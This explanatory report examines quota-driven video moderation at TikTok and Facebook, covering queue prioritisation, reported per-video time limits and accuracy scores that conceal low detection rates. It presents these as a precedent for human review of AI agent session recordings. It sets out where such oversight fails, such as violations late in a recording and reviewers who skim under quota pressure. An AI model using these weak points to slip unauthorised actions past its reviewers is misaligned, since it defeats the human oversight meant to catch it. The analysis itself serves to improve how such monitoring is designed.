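# Quota-driven video content moderation as a precedent for reviewing recordings of AI agents

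## How videos reach human moderators and are decided

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on violations. Large platforms ban, among many other things, sexual images of children, incitement to violence, the sale of illegal drugs and the use of fake identities. Software does much of the checking. Commercial content moderators do the rest, spending full shifts at a screen deciding on one item after another. They are employed by the platform or by a firm it hires. On a video platform such as TikTok, a moderator may decide hundreds of clips a day under a quota, which is the number of videos the employer expects a moderator to decide in an hour or a shift.

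People still review videos because many of the rules depend on context. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey written at Facebook, gives the example of a bloody body, which is probably forbidden but may be allowed if the scene is a birth. A slur may be harmless when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. Such cases often depend on intent, which even human reviewers find very hard to judge, according to the survey.

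### From upload to flag

When someone uploads a video to TikTok, such as a forty-second clip of a fight outside a bar, software examines it before anyone else can see it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general in April, describes the process. Image models look for objects such as weapons and hate symbols. Audio models compare the soundtrack with a bank of sounds from earlier violations, and text models check the title, description and hashtags. TikTok has also begun to use large language models, including some that process images as well as text.

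If the software finds no violation, the clip goes live. If it finds one with high confidence, it removes the clip automatically. TikTok says it reserves automatic removal for the clearest cases, such as nudity or threats to young people's safety. Our bar fight would probably fall between the two, because it might be an assault, a scene from a film or a news report. The software would then send it to a moderator, and the clip would go live only if the moderator found no violation.

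A clip that passes the first check can still be reviewed later. Any user can report it, and outside organisations with expertise in a particular harm have their own reporting channel. A video with a high view count may also be sent to a moderator without a complaint, because a mistake about a popular video reaches more people. Halevy and colleagues gave a second reason to recheck popular posts, which is that viewers' responses provide evidence. For example, a post is more likely to be a hoax if it has been shown a thousand times and fifteen commenters have called it false.

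Live posts are handled in different ways while they wait for a decision. The 2020 survey describes demotion, in which the network ranks a flagged post lower so that fewer people see it during the check. The survey also explains why moderators receive so much harmless material. Because a missed violation can do severe damage, engineers deliberately set the software to favour a high detection rate (the share of actual violations it catches) and leave people to dismiss the false alarms.

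### The queue

At Facebook, a flagged post became a "job", one reviewing task attached to one piece of content. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) described in *QUEST* how jobs moved from there. They built a simulator that let Facebook's managers test a change, such as moving work between sites, before making it. The paper is five years old and conceals the company's true volumes, so it is better evidence for how the system worked than for its size.

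A queue is an ordered list of items waiting for a human decision. Facebook kept many of them, each holding similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one region. Two users who reported the same post could create two jobs, and a complaint about a whole page could create a separate job for each post on it. Reviewers had listed skills, mainly languages and types of violation, and the system offered them only matching jobs. If no one with the right language was available, the job moved to another queue.

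Reviewing videos in the order they arrive takes no account of harm. A video that is spreading needs review sooner than one that nobody watches. Makhijani and colleagues therefore proposed a "review value", an estimate of how many bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on how many views the post is likely to get, how severe the suspected violation is and how long the review will take.

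Suppose two clips look equally severe. One is expected to reach another 100,000 viewers and takes thirty seconds to review; the other is expected to reach 20,000 and takes ten. Dividing viewers by seconds gives about 3,300 for the first and 2,000 for the second, so moderators review the first clip first. If that clip took a full minute to review, its score would drop to about 1,700 and the second clip would go first. Under this kind of rule, long clips need a large expected audience or a serious suspected violation to rank high in the queue.

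Other formulas in the paper serve other aims. For reports that might escalate into something urgent, the authors tested

priority = *p* + α × *c*(*t*)

where *p* is a classifier's estimate of the chance of escalation, *c*(*t*) grows with the time *t* that the job has already waited, and α sets how much waiting counts. With a small α the urgent reports get a quick answer and some ordinary ones miss their deadline. A larger α reverses that. Another formula multiplied predicted views by a weight for posts that seemed to concern civic matters, health or COVID. In simulation, raising the weight got more of those posts reviewed and fewer widely seen posts overall, though a modest weight captured at least half of the possible gain at a small cost. Someone has to pick these numbers, and the choice settles which violations people never get round to seeing.

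The system also had to choose between queues. Strict ranking empties the most important queue first, which can leave little or no reviewer time for the others. Reviewers' time can instead be split by percentage, say 60 to 40. In the simulation, strict ranking produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there were more of them.

In one scenario in the paper, reviewers were available for 1,660 hours and had 1,601 hours of work, and the average job took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. A proposed reassignment raised the work to 1,653 hours with the same staff. Reviewers would then have been busy 99.6% of the time, up only slightly from 96.4%, but the average job would have taken 1,343 seconds, more than twenty-two minutes. An operation this close to its limit can either hire more reviewers or have them spend less time on each item. Quotas push reviewers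 to cut this handling time, which runs from opening an item to recording a decision on it and includes any checking of the rules.

### The decision

When the bar-fight clip reaches the top of the list, a moderator opens it and can leave it up, restrict it, remove it or pass it to someone else. TikTok can restrict a video by barring it from the For You feed, the stream of recommendations that most users watch, by keeping it from younger users or by making it harder to find in search. A moderator may also send a video to a specialist team, as TikTok does with suspected misinformation. On Facebook's system, reviewers could also pause a video that needed watching over time, and it would come back to the queue later.

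The moderator also has to label the video with the rule it breaks. TikTok tells the uploader why it removed a video and feeds moderators' decisions back into the models that check videos automatically, so a wrong label can misinform the uploader and make the models less accurate.

Software reduces this work in two ways, the first of which is matching. Once TikTok has identified a violation, similarity detection can catch identical and near-identical copies, so moderators need not review every re-upload. For known images of child sexual abuse, the company checks uploads against lists of digital fingerprints compiled by child-protection organisations. Halevy and colleagues described the same approach in fact-checking. When a model found a post identical to one that fact-checkers had already rated, it applied the existing rating to the copy, so the fact-checkers could spend their time on new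 claims.

The second is pointing moderators to specific parts of a video. TikTok has software that marks suspect items in individual frames and can extract a video's separate factual claims for a moderator to assess directly. In the bar-fight clip, it might mark a knife 31 seconds in. In principle, the moderator could then jump to that moment and skip the rest.

*Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026) reports that moderators had to watch the whole video, mostly at double speed. It draws on interviews with eleven current and former TikTok workers in London in 2025, one of whom said the same rule applied to livestreams, even ones that ran for hours. The sample is small and a trade union supported the research, but the account does not really contradict TikTok's. The company says the marks help moderators examine a video and the context around the marked item, and does not say they may skip the rest.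 Several interviewees described clips that begin harmlessly and turn violent near the end, and a moderator who relied on the marks would miss whatever the software had missed. Marking probably speeds up recognition, and faster playback probably accounts for much of the remaining time saved.

Some videos are reviewed more than once. According to the 2020 survey, a post comes down only when several reviewers agree that it breaks the rules. Gebrekidan's interviewees said that at TikTok, disagreements go to a quality analyst, who also checks moderators' accuracy, and that uploaders can appeal a removal to another round of human review.

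### Who decides, and how much is left to them

TikTok says that thousands of safety professionals work on the platform and that it moderates in more than 70 languages. Many of the moderators work for outsourcing companies. Gebrekidan describes one early recruit in London who moderated videos in a native language until the company gave that work to contractors, many of them in Portugal. The recruit then moved to livestreams until those went to contractors too, and ended up on English livestreams. Another interviewee said the operation was almost entirely outsourced by 2025. Gebrekidan reports that, for a time, moderators in countries such as Kenya, hired through the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, received the most graphic videos first, and London staff received what was left. TikTok later dropped that arrangement, and London moderators began to see more of the worst material.

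Since 2025 TikTok has also been shrinking its own teams. Its plan to lay off hundreds of London moderators dates from August 2025 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The company told British MPs that AI, third parties and specialist teams would make moderation faster and better, but it did not give them the data or risk assessment behind that claim, according to *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (Nation.Cymru, 2025). Another round of cuts followed in July 2026, including about 300 jobs in Dublin. TikTok said it was concentrating staff in fewer hubs and did not attribute the cuts to AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*). A month later it announced that it would close its Nashville office, which had 250 jobs (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*).

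In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published, fewer than one in two hundred. Automated systems made 183.3 million of those removals, or 97.4%, the highest share so far. These figures come from TikTok's quarterly enforcement report, as reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a republished article from the Nairobi outlet Capital FM. The other roughly 5 million videos, about 55,000 a day, were presumably removed after a person had looked at them.

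The 97.4% figure is a share of removals, so it does not measure how much of the moderation work machines do. It excludes clips that moderators watch and leave up, though reviewing them is the same job as reviewing clips they remove.

Social Media Today, drawing on the disclosure that EU law requires of TikTok, reports that the platform removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators shared the remaining 6 million or so removals equally, each would have made roughly 1,600 in six months, or about thirteen per working day. This estimate is crude, because uploads may include more than videos and moderators also handle livestreams and appeals. But a moderator gets through hundreds of videos in a shift, so moderators probably find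 few violations among the videos they review and leave most of them up, perhaps under some restriction.

The human share may well keep falling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was starting to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Meta is also beginning to use AI in measuring how much violating content remains on its platforms. It has relied on human reviewers to label samples for this task.

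### From videos to recordings of AI agents

The same arrangement of software flags, an ordered queue and a person deciding under time pressure could in principle be used for material that isn't uploaded for an audience, such as recordings of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task on a computer by itself, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms, editing files and sending messages. An agent session recording is a screen video, or a series of screenshots, showing what the agent did during a task.

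Several parties might want a person to review recordings of an AI agent's sessions. The developer may want to know whether the agent took unauthorised steps. So may a company that lets the agent into its accounts or customer records, or an outside evaluator testing the developer's assurances. Like moderation managers, they would all soon have more recordings than anyone can watch, and ideally very few would contain anything wrong. Video moderation is the obvious precedent, since platforms have spent years getting large numbers of people to judge recordings quickly. The question is what reviewers would find and miss if they went through agent recordings in the same way, under quotas and accuracy targets.

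## Reported quotas and the seconds they leave for each video

Platforms publish how many videos they remove, but outsiders learn about quotas mostly from moderators, their unions and their lawyers. By these accounts, quotas for short videos leave roughly ten to forty seconds of working time per item. The difference matters to anyone thinking of copying the method, because a person can watch most short clips through in forty seconds, and perhaps look something up, but often can't reach the end in ten.

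### The reported targets

The most detailed account, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok’s boom* (2022), draws on interviews with nine people in Bogotá, Colombia, who moderated TikTok videos for Teleperformance. One, whom the article calls Álvaro, had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each one. Others reported daily targets of 900 to 1,000. A moderator who worked on longer videos, of up to a minute, had to review only 200 to 250 per shift.

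In London, Gebrekidan's interviewees described a target of 1,000 videos a day, which TikTok later changed to 172 an hour.

The sources for the Moroccan figures are further removed from the original account. In 2022 Business Insider interviewed nine current and former TikTok moderators in Morocco who worked through outsourcing companies. Erb (2022) summarised the investigation for the same outlet in *TikTok's Moroccan content moderators speak out about psychological distress, low pay*, reporting that the moderators called their goals impossible to reach. The numbers come from one of them, Samira, who joined the outsourcing firm Majorel in July 2020 to moderate TikTok's live videos. According to Vietnam Insiders, a news site that retold the story, her quota began at 200 videos an hour, and three months later a manager raised it, leaving about ten seconds for each video. *The Horrifying Videos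 Overseas TikTok Moderators are Exposed To* (2022), from the American anti-pornography campaign Fight the New Drug, puts the new quota at 360 an hour. Other retellings give only the ten seconds, and the campaign may have calculated its figure by dividing an hour by ten seconds.

Majorel also employed James Oyange Odhiambo, a TikTok moderator in Nairobi. His lawyers alleged in a letter to the companies that he sometimes had to watch 250 to 350 videos an hour, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya ex TikTok moderator alleges trauma and unfair dismissal*.

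Two former moderators in the United States sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in 2022. In the suit, they said that moderators had to review videos "for no longer than 25 seconds", according to Michigan Public's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos* (2022). The newest and least precise figure comes from *Against the Clock App* (2026), an article in the British socialist magazine Tribune that draws on interviews in several regions. It reports that some TikTok moderators had to classify more than a hundred short videos an hour.

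Two further figures concern items other than videos. A moderator for the dating app Bumble told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) of a target of 100 abuse reports an hour. In a lawsuit announced by the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, the US government alleged that TikTok's reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds per account deciding whether it belonged to a child. The TikTok figure is for time spent rather than a target.

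| Place and date | Employer | Reported target | Seconds per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá, 2022 | Teleperformance, for TikTok | 900 short videos a day | 28 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, interviews |
| Bogotá, 2022 | Teleperformance, for TikTok | 200–250 longer videos a shift | 101–126 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, interviews |
| London, before the hourly target | TikTok | 1,000 videos a day | 25 | Gebrekidan, interviews, union support |
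| London, by 2025 | TikTok | 172 videos an hour | 21 | Gebrekidan, interviews, union support |
| Morocco, 2020 | Majorel, for TikTok | 200 live videos an hour | 18 | Vietnam Insiders, second-hand |
| Morocco, three months later | Majorel, for TikTok | about 10 seconds a video | 10 | Vietnam Insiders, second-hand |
| Nairobi, 2023 | Majorel, for TikTok | 250–350 videos an hour, at times | 10–14 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lawyers' letter |
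| United States, 2021 | Telus and Atrium, for TikTok | no more than 25 seconds a video | 25 at most | Michigan Public, lawsuit |
| Several countries, 2026 | TikTok's moderation offices | more than 100 short videos an hour | under 36 | Tribune, interviews |
| Bumble, 2023 | Not named | 100 abuse reports an hour | 36 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, interview |
| TikTok age checks, 2020 | TikTok | none reported; actual average | 5–7 | FTC, lawsuit |

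For daily and per-shift targets, the seconds assume seven hours of work after breaks, which is what Álvaro had.

### How good the figures are

The table makes the evidence look broader than it is. Both Moroccan rows come from one moderator. The American lawsuit repeats the Colombian evidence and does not independently confirm it. *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Young and Velez, 2022) refers to quotas of up to 1,000 videos a day with 15 seconds for each, but the footnote to that passage cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's article about Bogotá.

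Numbers also change as people repeat them. Local News Matters' *TikTok content moderators allege in lawsuit they were forced to watch gruesome* (2023) describes a feed of "25-second video clips", but the 25 seconds was apparently a limit on reviewing time, not the length of the videos.

The lawsuit might have resolved the matter, since TikTok's software would presumably have logged every decision. ByteDance and TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration in their *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022). The judge let the case proceed in May 2023, according to Goldman's *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit* (2023), but a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In August 2025, TikTok settled with Young on undisclosed terms and the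 judge dismissed the suit without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025).

Selection bias is also a problem, because people who talk to a reporter, a union or a lawyer about their job are probably unhappier with it than their colleagues. The best corrective is The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), which looks back on conversations with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Many thought their targets were attainable, others thought them unsustainable, and opinions differed a good deal between companies and teams.

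Even so, the accounts are probably not far wrong about the general pace. They come from people with different employers on several continents, over about six years, and nearly all the figures for short videos fall in the same range. The companies have not offered other figures. TikTok declined to comment on the American lawsuit, and neither TikTok nor Teleperformance answered the detailed allegations from Colombia. In 2022, and again in 2025 when Turkish moderators complained, TikTok replied that it strives to promote a "caring working environment". Teleperformance said it was committed to its employees' wellbeing, and Telus pointed to its mental health programme. None of the companies disputed a target in these replies.

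### From a target to seconds

A target of 172 videos an hour leaves about 21 seconds for each. Converting a daily target requires knowing how many hours moderators actually work, which reports often leave out.

Álvaro's shift ran from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks, which left 28 seconds for each of 900 videos. Including the breaks would raise the figure to 36. Moderators in Turkey told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they worked shifts of eight to nine hours, with a 45-minute lunch and four 15-minute breaks (*TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings*, 2025). If they had a quota of 1,000 videos, they would have 22 to 26 seconds for each, or 29 to 32 if the breaks were included.

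Álvaro's 28 seconds per video and the 15 seconds he said he had for viewing can both be right, because viewing is only part of handling time. Watching 900 videos for 15 seconds each takes three hours and 45 minutes. The remaining three hours and 15 minutes gave him 13 seconds per video to choose the rule that applied, record the decision and load the next clip. On handling time, London was faster, at 21 seconds per video compared with Álvaro's 28. Comparing London's 21 seconds with his 15 seconds of viewing would wrongly suggest that Colombian moderators worked much faster.

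The London change from a daily to an hourly target could have raised or lowered the quota, depending on how many hours moderators worked, which is not reported. At 172 videos an hour, a moderator would reach the old daily target of 1,000 after about five hours and 50 minutes. The new target would mean about 1,200 videos over seven working hours, a rise of a fifth, but slightly fewer than 1,000 over five and a half. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees mentioned eight-hour days, so the quota probably rose.

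A limit per video also differs from an average. The American moderators had ten and a half hours of work in a twelve-hour day, enough for about 1,500 videos if each took the full 25 seconds. The lawsuit alleged that some moderators viewed thousands a day, and even 2,000 would leave less than 19 seconds for each. Moderators who viewed that many must have decided many videos in well under 25 seconds or had more than one open at a time.

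Finally, items differ in how much there is to review. The Bumble moderator described cases that needed almost no thought, such as an unwanted nude picture, which meant an immediate block. Thirty-six seconds may be enough for that but far too little for a long conversation. Videos also differ in length, and the Bogotá moderator with the longer clips had about four times as long for each as Álvaro did.

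### How moderators keep up

At normal speed, the forty-second clip of a fight outside a bar takes nearly twice as long to watch as London's quota allows. At double speed it takes 20 seconds, which leaves about one second to decide and choose a label. Morocco's quota allows ten seconds, so a moderator watching from the start at double speed would get halfway through and miss a knife that appears after 31 seconds.

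A moderator can still spend longer on such a clip by spending less time on dance videos and other plainly harmless material. Meeting the quota therefore depends on a steady supply of easy items. The quota also gives moderators a reason to treat doubtful items as easy ones.

Moderators Young and Velez say they often watched several videos at once to meet their speed quotas. Watching two videos side by side at normal speed covers as much footage as watching one at double speed, but nobody can properly follow two soundtracks at once. Sound mattered in this job because moderators could choose to leave a video up but mute it.

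Moderators can also save time by relying on memory instead of checking the guidelines. London moderators had one minute to consult them, nearly as long as the quota allows for three videos. If one video in twenty needed the full minute, the average time left per video for everything else would fall from 21 seconds to 18, and if one in ten did, it would fall to 15.

Moderators can't rely much on memory when the rules keep changing. According to the American suit, the number of tags for labelling violations had grown from 20 to 100. Young and Velez allege that the tags changed almost daily and that some instructions arrived in Chinese, so moderators had to put them through translation websites first. Tribune's interviewees likewise described weekly or daily updates, sometimes in the middle of a shift. More tags and more updates lengthen the work on each video, so a fixed quota becomes harder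 to meet.

When videos of people eating live animals set off a phobia, Claudia, one of the Colombian moderators, covered her screen and waited ten seconds. A decision adds the same amount to a productivity count whether or not the moderator watched the video.

These accounts explain how moderators save time, but none of them measures how many violations slip through as a result.

### What happens to those who fall behind

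In Bogotá, Álvaro earned a base salary of 1.2 million pesos a month, only slightly above the Colombian minimum. Meeting his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy could add 300,000 pesos, or 25%. He once reviewed only 700 videos in a shift, averaging 36 seconds each, which was eight seconds over the target. He received a disciplinary notice, known as an "action form", for "work avoidance". He received another for returning from a break a few minutes late. A moderator with an action form gets no bonus that month.

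Some of his colleagues usually received the bonus, some received it only occasionally, and one called it impossible to get. Two said they had missed out unfairly despite meeting their targets or being among the best in their department.

Majorel's Moroccan moderators lost a $50 bonus and were reprimanded when they missed their targets, according to Vietnam Insiders. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to roughly 100 workers. Virtually all the moderators among them had pay that varied with performance, and several had lost their jobs for missing targets. Young and Velez allege that TikTok withheld pay when moderators were away from its reviewing software for longer than their permitted breaks, and that slow moderators got the worst shifts and lost chances of promotion. The software flagged breaks of even a couple of minutes, according to the allegations summarised by the U.S. District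 Court for the Northern District of California (2023).

London moderators also had a utilisation rate, the share of their scheduled time that they spent reviewing. One told Gebrekidan that even a trip to the toilet lowered it, and that meetings and wellness sessions didn't count towards it. At 172 videos an hour, a moderator who steps away for five minutes misses 14 videos, and has to average 19 seconds a video instead of 21 to make them up within the hour. Tribune reports that TikTok officially advises moderators to step away when harmful content affects them, but that doing so lowers their count for the day.

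Some of the pressure comes from being compared with colleagues. Another London interviewee said that someone who did 0.2% better might get a bonus that others missed. In *Behind the "For You"* (2026), Lúcio, a pseudonymous moderator with four years' experience at outsourcing firms and ByteDance, also describes constant competition between colleagues. A moderator with a fixed quota can slow down after reaching it and take more care over the last videos of the day, but a moderator who is ranked against colleagues cannot, because one of them may still be working faster.

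### Counts, averages and untimed review

There is a good case for having some kind of target, although the companies' replies don't defend the quotas. An employer has to know how many people to hire. Suppose 100,000 videos arrive each day and each moderator works for seven hours. Reviewing them takes about 83 moderators at 21 seconds a video and 111 at 28 seconds, which raises the wage bill by a third. If the employer doesn't hire the extra people, videos wait, and Makhijani and colleagues' simulation at Facebook showed that delays grow sharply when reviewers are almost fully occupied. The delay harms users, either because a violent clip stays up or because a harmless one stays blocked. A target also helps a manager notice someone who is struggling, and it keeps quick workers from having to make up for slow ones.

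A fixed count is the simplest quota. Moderators can follow their own progress and, if they know the number, argue about it, which is one reason the Bureau of Investigative Journalism wants employers to explain targets and let staff query them. But a fixed count treats unlike items as equal. Tribune describes a moderator in Johannesburg who replays footage of teenagers harming themselves to find every violation, while a colleague nearby, with the same productivity target, looks through cooking videos and dance trends. Separate targets for each queue, like the one for longer videos in Bogotá, would help only if the items within each queue are reasonably alike.

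An employer can instead set an average handling time. A count of 172 an hour and an average of 21 seconds are equivalent for a moderator who never leaves the screen. For one who takes ten minutes off, the count leaves 17 seconds a video, whereas the average stays at 21 because the clock runs only while an item is open. That advantage disappears if the employer also enforces a utilisation rate, since

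videos per paid hour = 3,600 × utilisation rate ÷ average handling time in seconds

and fixing both numbers on the right fixes the count on the left.

An average time target leaves time for hard cases if the employer doesn't also cap the time for each video. A moderator who decides 160 easy videos in 15 seconds each has 20 minutes left in the hour for 12 hard ones, or 100 seconds each. Under a strict limit of 25 seconds per video, the moderator couldn't use the time saved on easy videos for the hard ones. Even with an average target, time spent checking the rules counts against the moderator because it is part of handling time.

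The third possibility is to give moderators as much time as the recording lasts. The London moderators worked this way when they had to watch entire livestreams. Of these arrangements, only this one guarantees time to reach a violation near the end. It is also very expensive, because a three-hour stream occupies a moderator for as long as 516 videos at the London rate. The employer also learns little from the hours worked, since a person can sit through a stream without paying attention.

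Moderators without a quota may still have to hurry, because those watching a stream that is still running have to decide as events unfold. Some livestream work has also had quotas. Samira's 200 items an hour were live videos, which left 18 seconds for each, so the items were probably short excerpts. An employer can therefore say that people review its livestreams whether its staff watch for hours or see only a few seconds of each.

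## How moderators' accuracy is scored and what the score leaves out

A productivity count can't show whether a moderator watched the videos, so employers have a second person re-judge some of each moderator's decisions. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of those decisions on which the two agree. It can determine the moderator's pay and, at some sites, whether they keep their job. The score fairly tests whether moderators apply the rules as their employer does, but it is a very poor measure of how many rule-breaking videos they catch, because such videos are usually a small part of the queue.

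### How a decision becomes a point

The fullest description of the procedure comes from *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), which is based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of a Phoenix, Arizona, office that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Facebook. One moderator, identified as Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week on posts of all kinds. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of these decisions at random, and a quality analyst judged the posts again. The analyst also worked for Cognizant and earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel. Full-time Facebook staff then rechecked some of the analyst's decisions, and Miguel's accuracy score was based on both rounds of review.

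Miguel had to choose both the right action for each post and the rule it broke. If he rightly removed a post but chose the wrong rule, he lost the point. Young and Velez say TikTok's American contractors had a similar requirement, because their tags had to match exactly the ones that TikTok's own moderators and managers would have chosen. The contractors also took weekly quizzes. Workers in Turkey told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that moderators there are marked against a separate team's decisions.

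Moderators can dispute a mark. In Phoenix, moderators called this "getting the point back", and they had good reason to try every time. Cognizant later made disputes harder by requiring an in-house expert on the rules to approve each appeal before the analyst saw it. Some disputes went to Facebook, which didn't always answer before the moderator lost the job. Moderators weren't supposed to lobby the analysts directly, but two former analysts told Newton it happened regularly. One of them said moderators had waited by his car and threatened him five or six times in a year.

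These disputes can only raise the score. Moderators will contest decisions the analyst marked wrong but have no reason to contest those marked right, so a mistake they share with the analyst still counts as correct. Miguel's example was an obvious heroin sale that he and the auditor both allowed. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he said. A wrong decision on the forty-second bar-fight clip would also count as correct if the moderator and the analyst both stopped watching before the knife appeared.

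The decision that moderators are scored against is sometimes unsettled. After the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, managers in Phoenix told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their internal news feed. So some of the errors in a score have little to do with how carefully moderators watched.

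### Thresholds and penalties

Employers reportedly demand accuracy scores ranging from 80% to 98%. The lowest figure comes from the original version of the American lawsuit, filed in March 2022, as the Virginia public radio station WVTF (2022) reported in *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos*. The amended complaint of November 2022 refers to rates of up to 90%. The Moroccan figure again comes from Samira, as retold by another news site, Vietnam Star. The local newspaper Creative Loafing Tampa took the figures for Facebook's site in Tampa, Florida, from a second investigation by Newton.

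| Site | Required score | Score reached | Penalty for falling short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, contractors for TikTok, 2022 | more than 80%; later "up to 90%" | not reported | punishment, not specified | WVTF; Young and Velez |
| London, TikTok, by 2025 | 90% | not reported | lower pay; improvement plan after three low scores in a row | Gebrekidan |
| Turkey, Telus for TikTok, 2025 | 94% | not reported | not reported | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
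| Morocco, Majorel for TikTok, 2020 | 95% | not reported | reprimand and loss of a $50 bonus | Vietnam Star |
| Phoenix, Cognizant for Facebook, 2019 | 95% | about 92% | coaching, then possible dismissal | Newton |
| Tampa, Cognizant for Facebook, 2019 | 98% | 92% | not reported | Creative Loafing Tampa |

London's improvement plan is officially a chance for moderators to do better, but Julius, one of Gebrekidan's interviewees, called it a way of letting workers go. Three former moderators in Phoenix described Cognizant's remedial programme similarly.

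Accuracy percentages are hard to compare across moderation sites. A site that counts a wrong label as an error will score lower than one that checks only whether the video should stay up, even if the moderators are equally good. Facebook's targets also differed between sites. In February 2019, its Phoenix site scored about 92% against a target of 95%. That June, its Tampa site also scored about 92%, but its target was 98%, and it ranked as Facebook's worst-performing site in North America.

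Moderators must meet these thresholds as well as the quota. At London's 172 videos an hour, a 90% score allows 17 mismatches an hour. The score doesn't distinguish between these mismatches, although some matter more to users than others.

### What a 95% score can hide

Any decision to mark or clear a video has one of four outcomes:

| | Moderator marks it as a violation | Moderator clears it |
|---|---|---|
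| **Video breaks the rules** | hit | miss |
| **Video is harmless** | false alarm | correct clearance |

Hits and correct clearances both count as matches if the reference decision is right. The detection rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, so it depends only on the top row.

Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of all videos under review that break the rules. Let *s* be the detection rate and *c* the share of harmless videos that the moderator correctly clears. Violations make up *p* of the queue and the moderator catches *s* of them, so hits are *p·s* of all decisions. Harmless videos make up the remaining 1 − *p*, so correct clearances are (1 − *p*)·*c*. Adding the two gives

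agreement = *p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*c*

If 1% of the videos break the rules, this becomes 0.01*s* + 0.99*c*. Going from catching no violations to catching all of them adds a single percentage point. Here are two moderators who have each decided 1,000 videos, ten of them violations:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct clearances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every violation | 10 | 0 | 50 | 940 | 95% |
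| Catches none | 0 | 10 | 40 | 950 | 95% |

The first moderator clears 94.9% of the harmless videos and the second clears 96.0%. A moderator whose detection rate falls anywhere between theirs can also score 95%.

A third moderator who clears all 1,000 videos without watching them scores 99%, which is above every threshold moderators have reported. A manager would probably notice someone who never removed anything. But a moderator who marks only what is obvious at a glance and clears the rest would look normal and score nearly as well. Working this way is also quickest, so under these conditions the accuracy target does little to restrain someone hurrying to meet a quota.

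A moderator can meet the accuracy threshold without catching any violations if violations are no more common than the mismatches the threshold allows. A moderator who catches nothing can still score 95% if up to 5% of the queue breaks the rules, or 80% if up to 20% does. When violations are more common than that, the score implies a minimum share that the moderator caught. If 10% of videos are violations, a moderator who scores 95% must have caught at least half of them. If half of the videos are violations, that moderator must have caught at least 90% of them.

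Moderators' queues are probably nearer the low end. Gebrekidan's interviewees estimated that around 3% of their videos could be graphic, though some graphic material is allowed and much rule-breaking material isn't graphic. Violations are rarer still across whole platforms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022 were hateful. Someone who approved a random sample of those tweets without reading them would be right about hate speech 99.7% of the time.

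The score is the share of checked decisions that matched, but people outside the industry easily mistake it for a detection rate. *Report Facebook has issues with a moderation site in Tampa Florida* (2019), on the website of the radio station WCVU, described Tampa as "filtering out just 92 percent of the bad stuff". The 92% was the site's score, and the site may have been catching far more or far less than that.

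### The same arithmetic in published figures for software

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The second half of 2025 was the first period for which they had to use a standard template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results from eight social networks. The figures describe software, not human moderators, but the formula is the same. (Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of marked items that really are violations.)

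| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Prevalence these figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
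| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1.1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three if they all describe the same set of decisions. For YouTube, the figures imply that a million items would include about 10,800 violations, of which the software would catch 16. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, 0.989, so the low recall can't be detected from accuracy alone. The low recall may well be a quirk of how YouTube calculated or filed the number, since Trujillo and colleagues found several other faults in its report.

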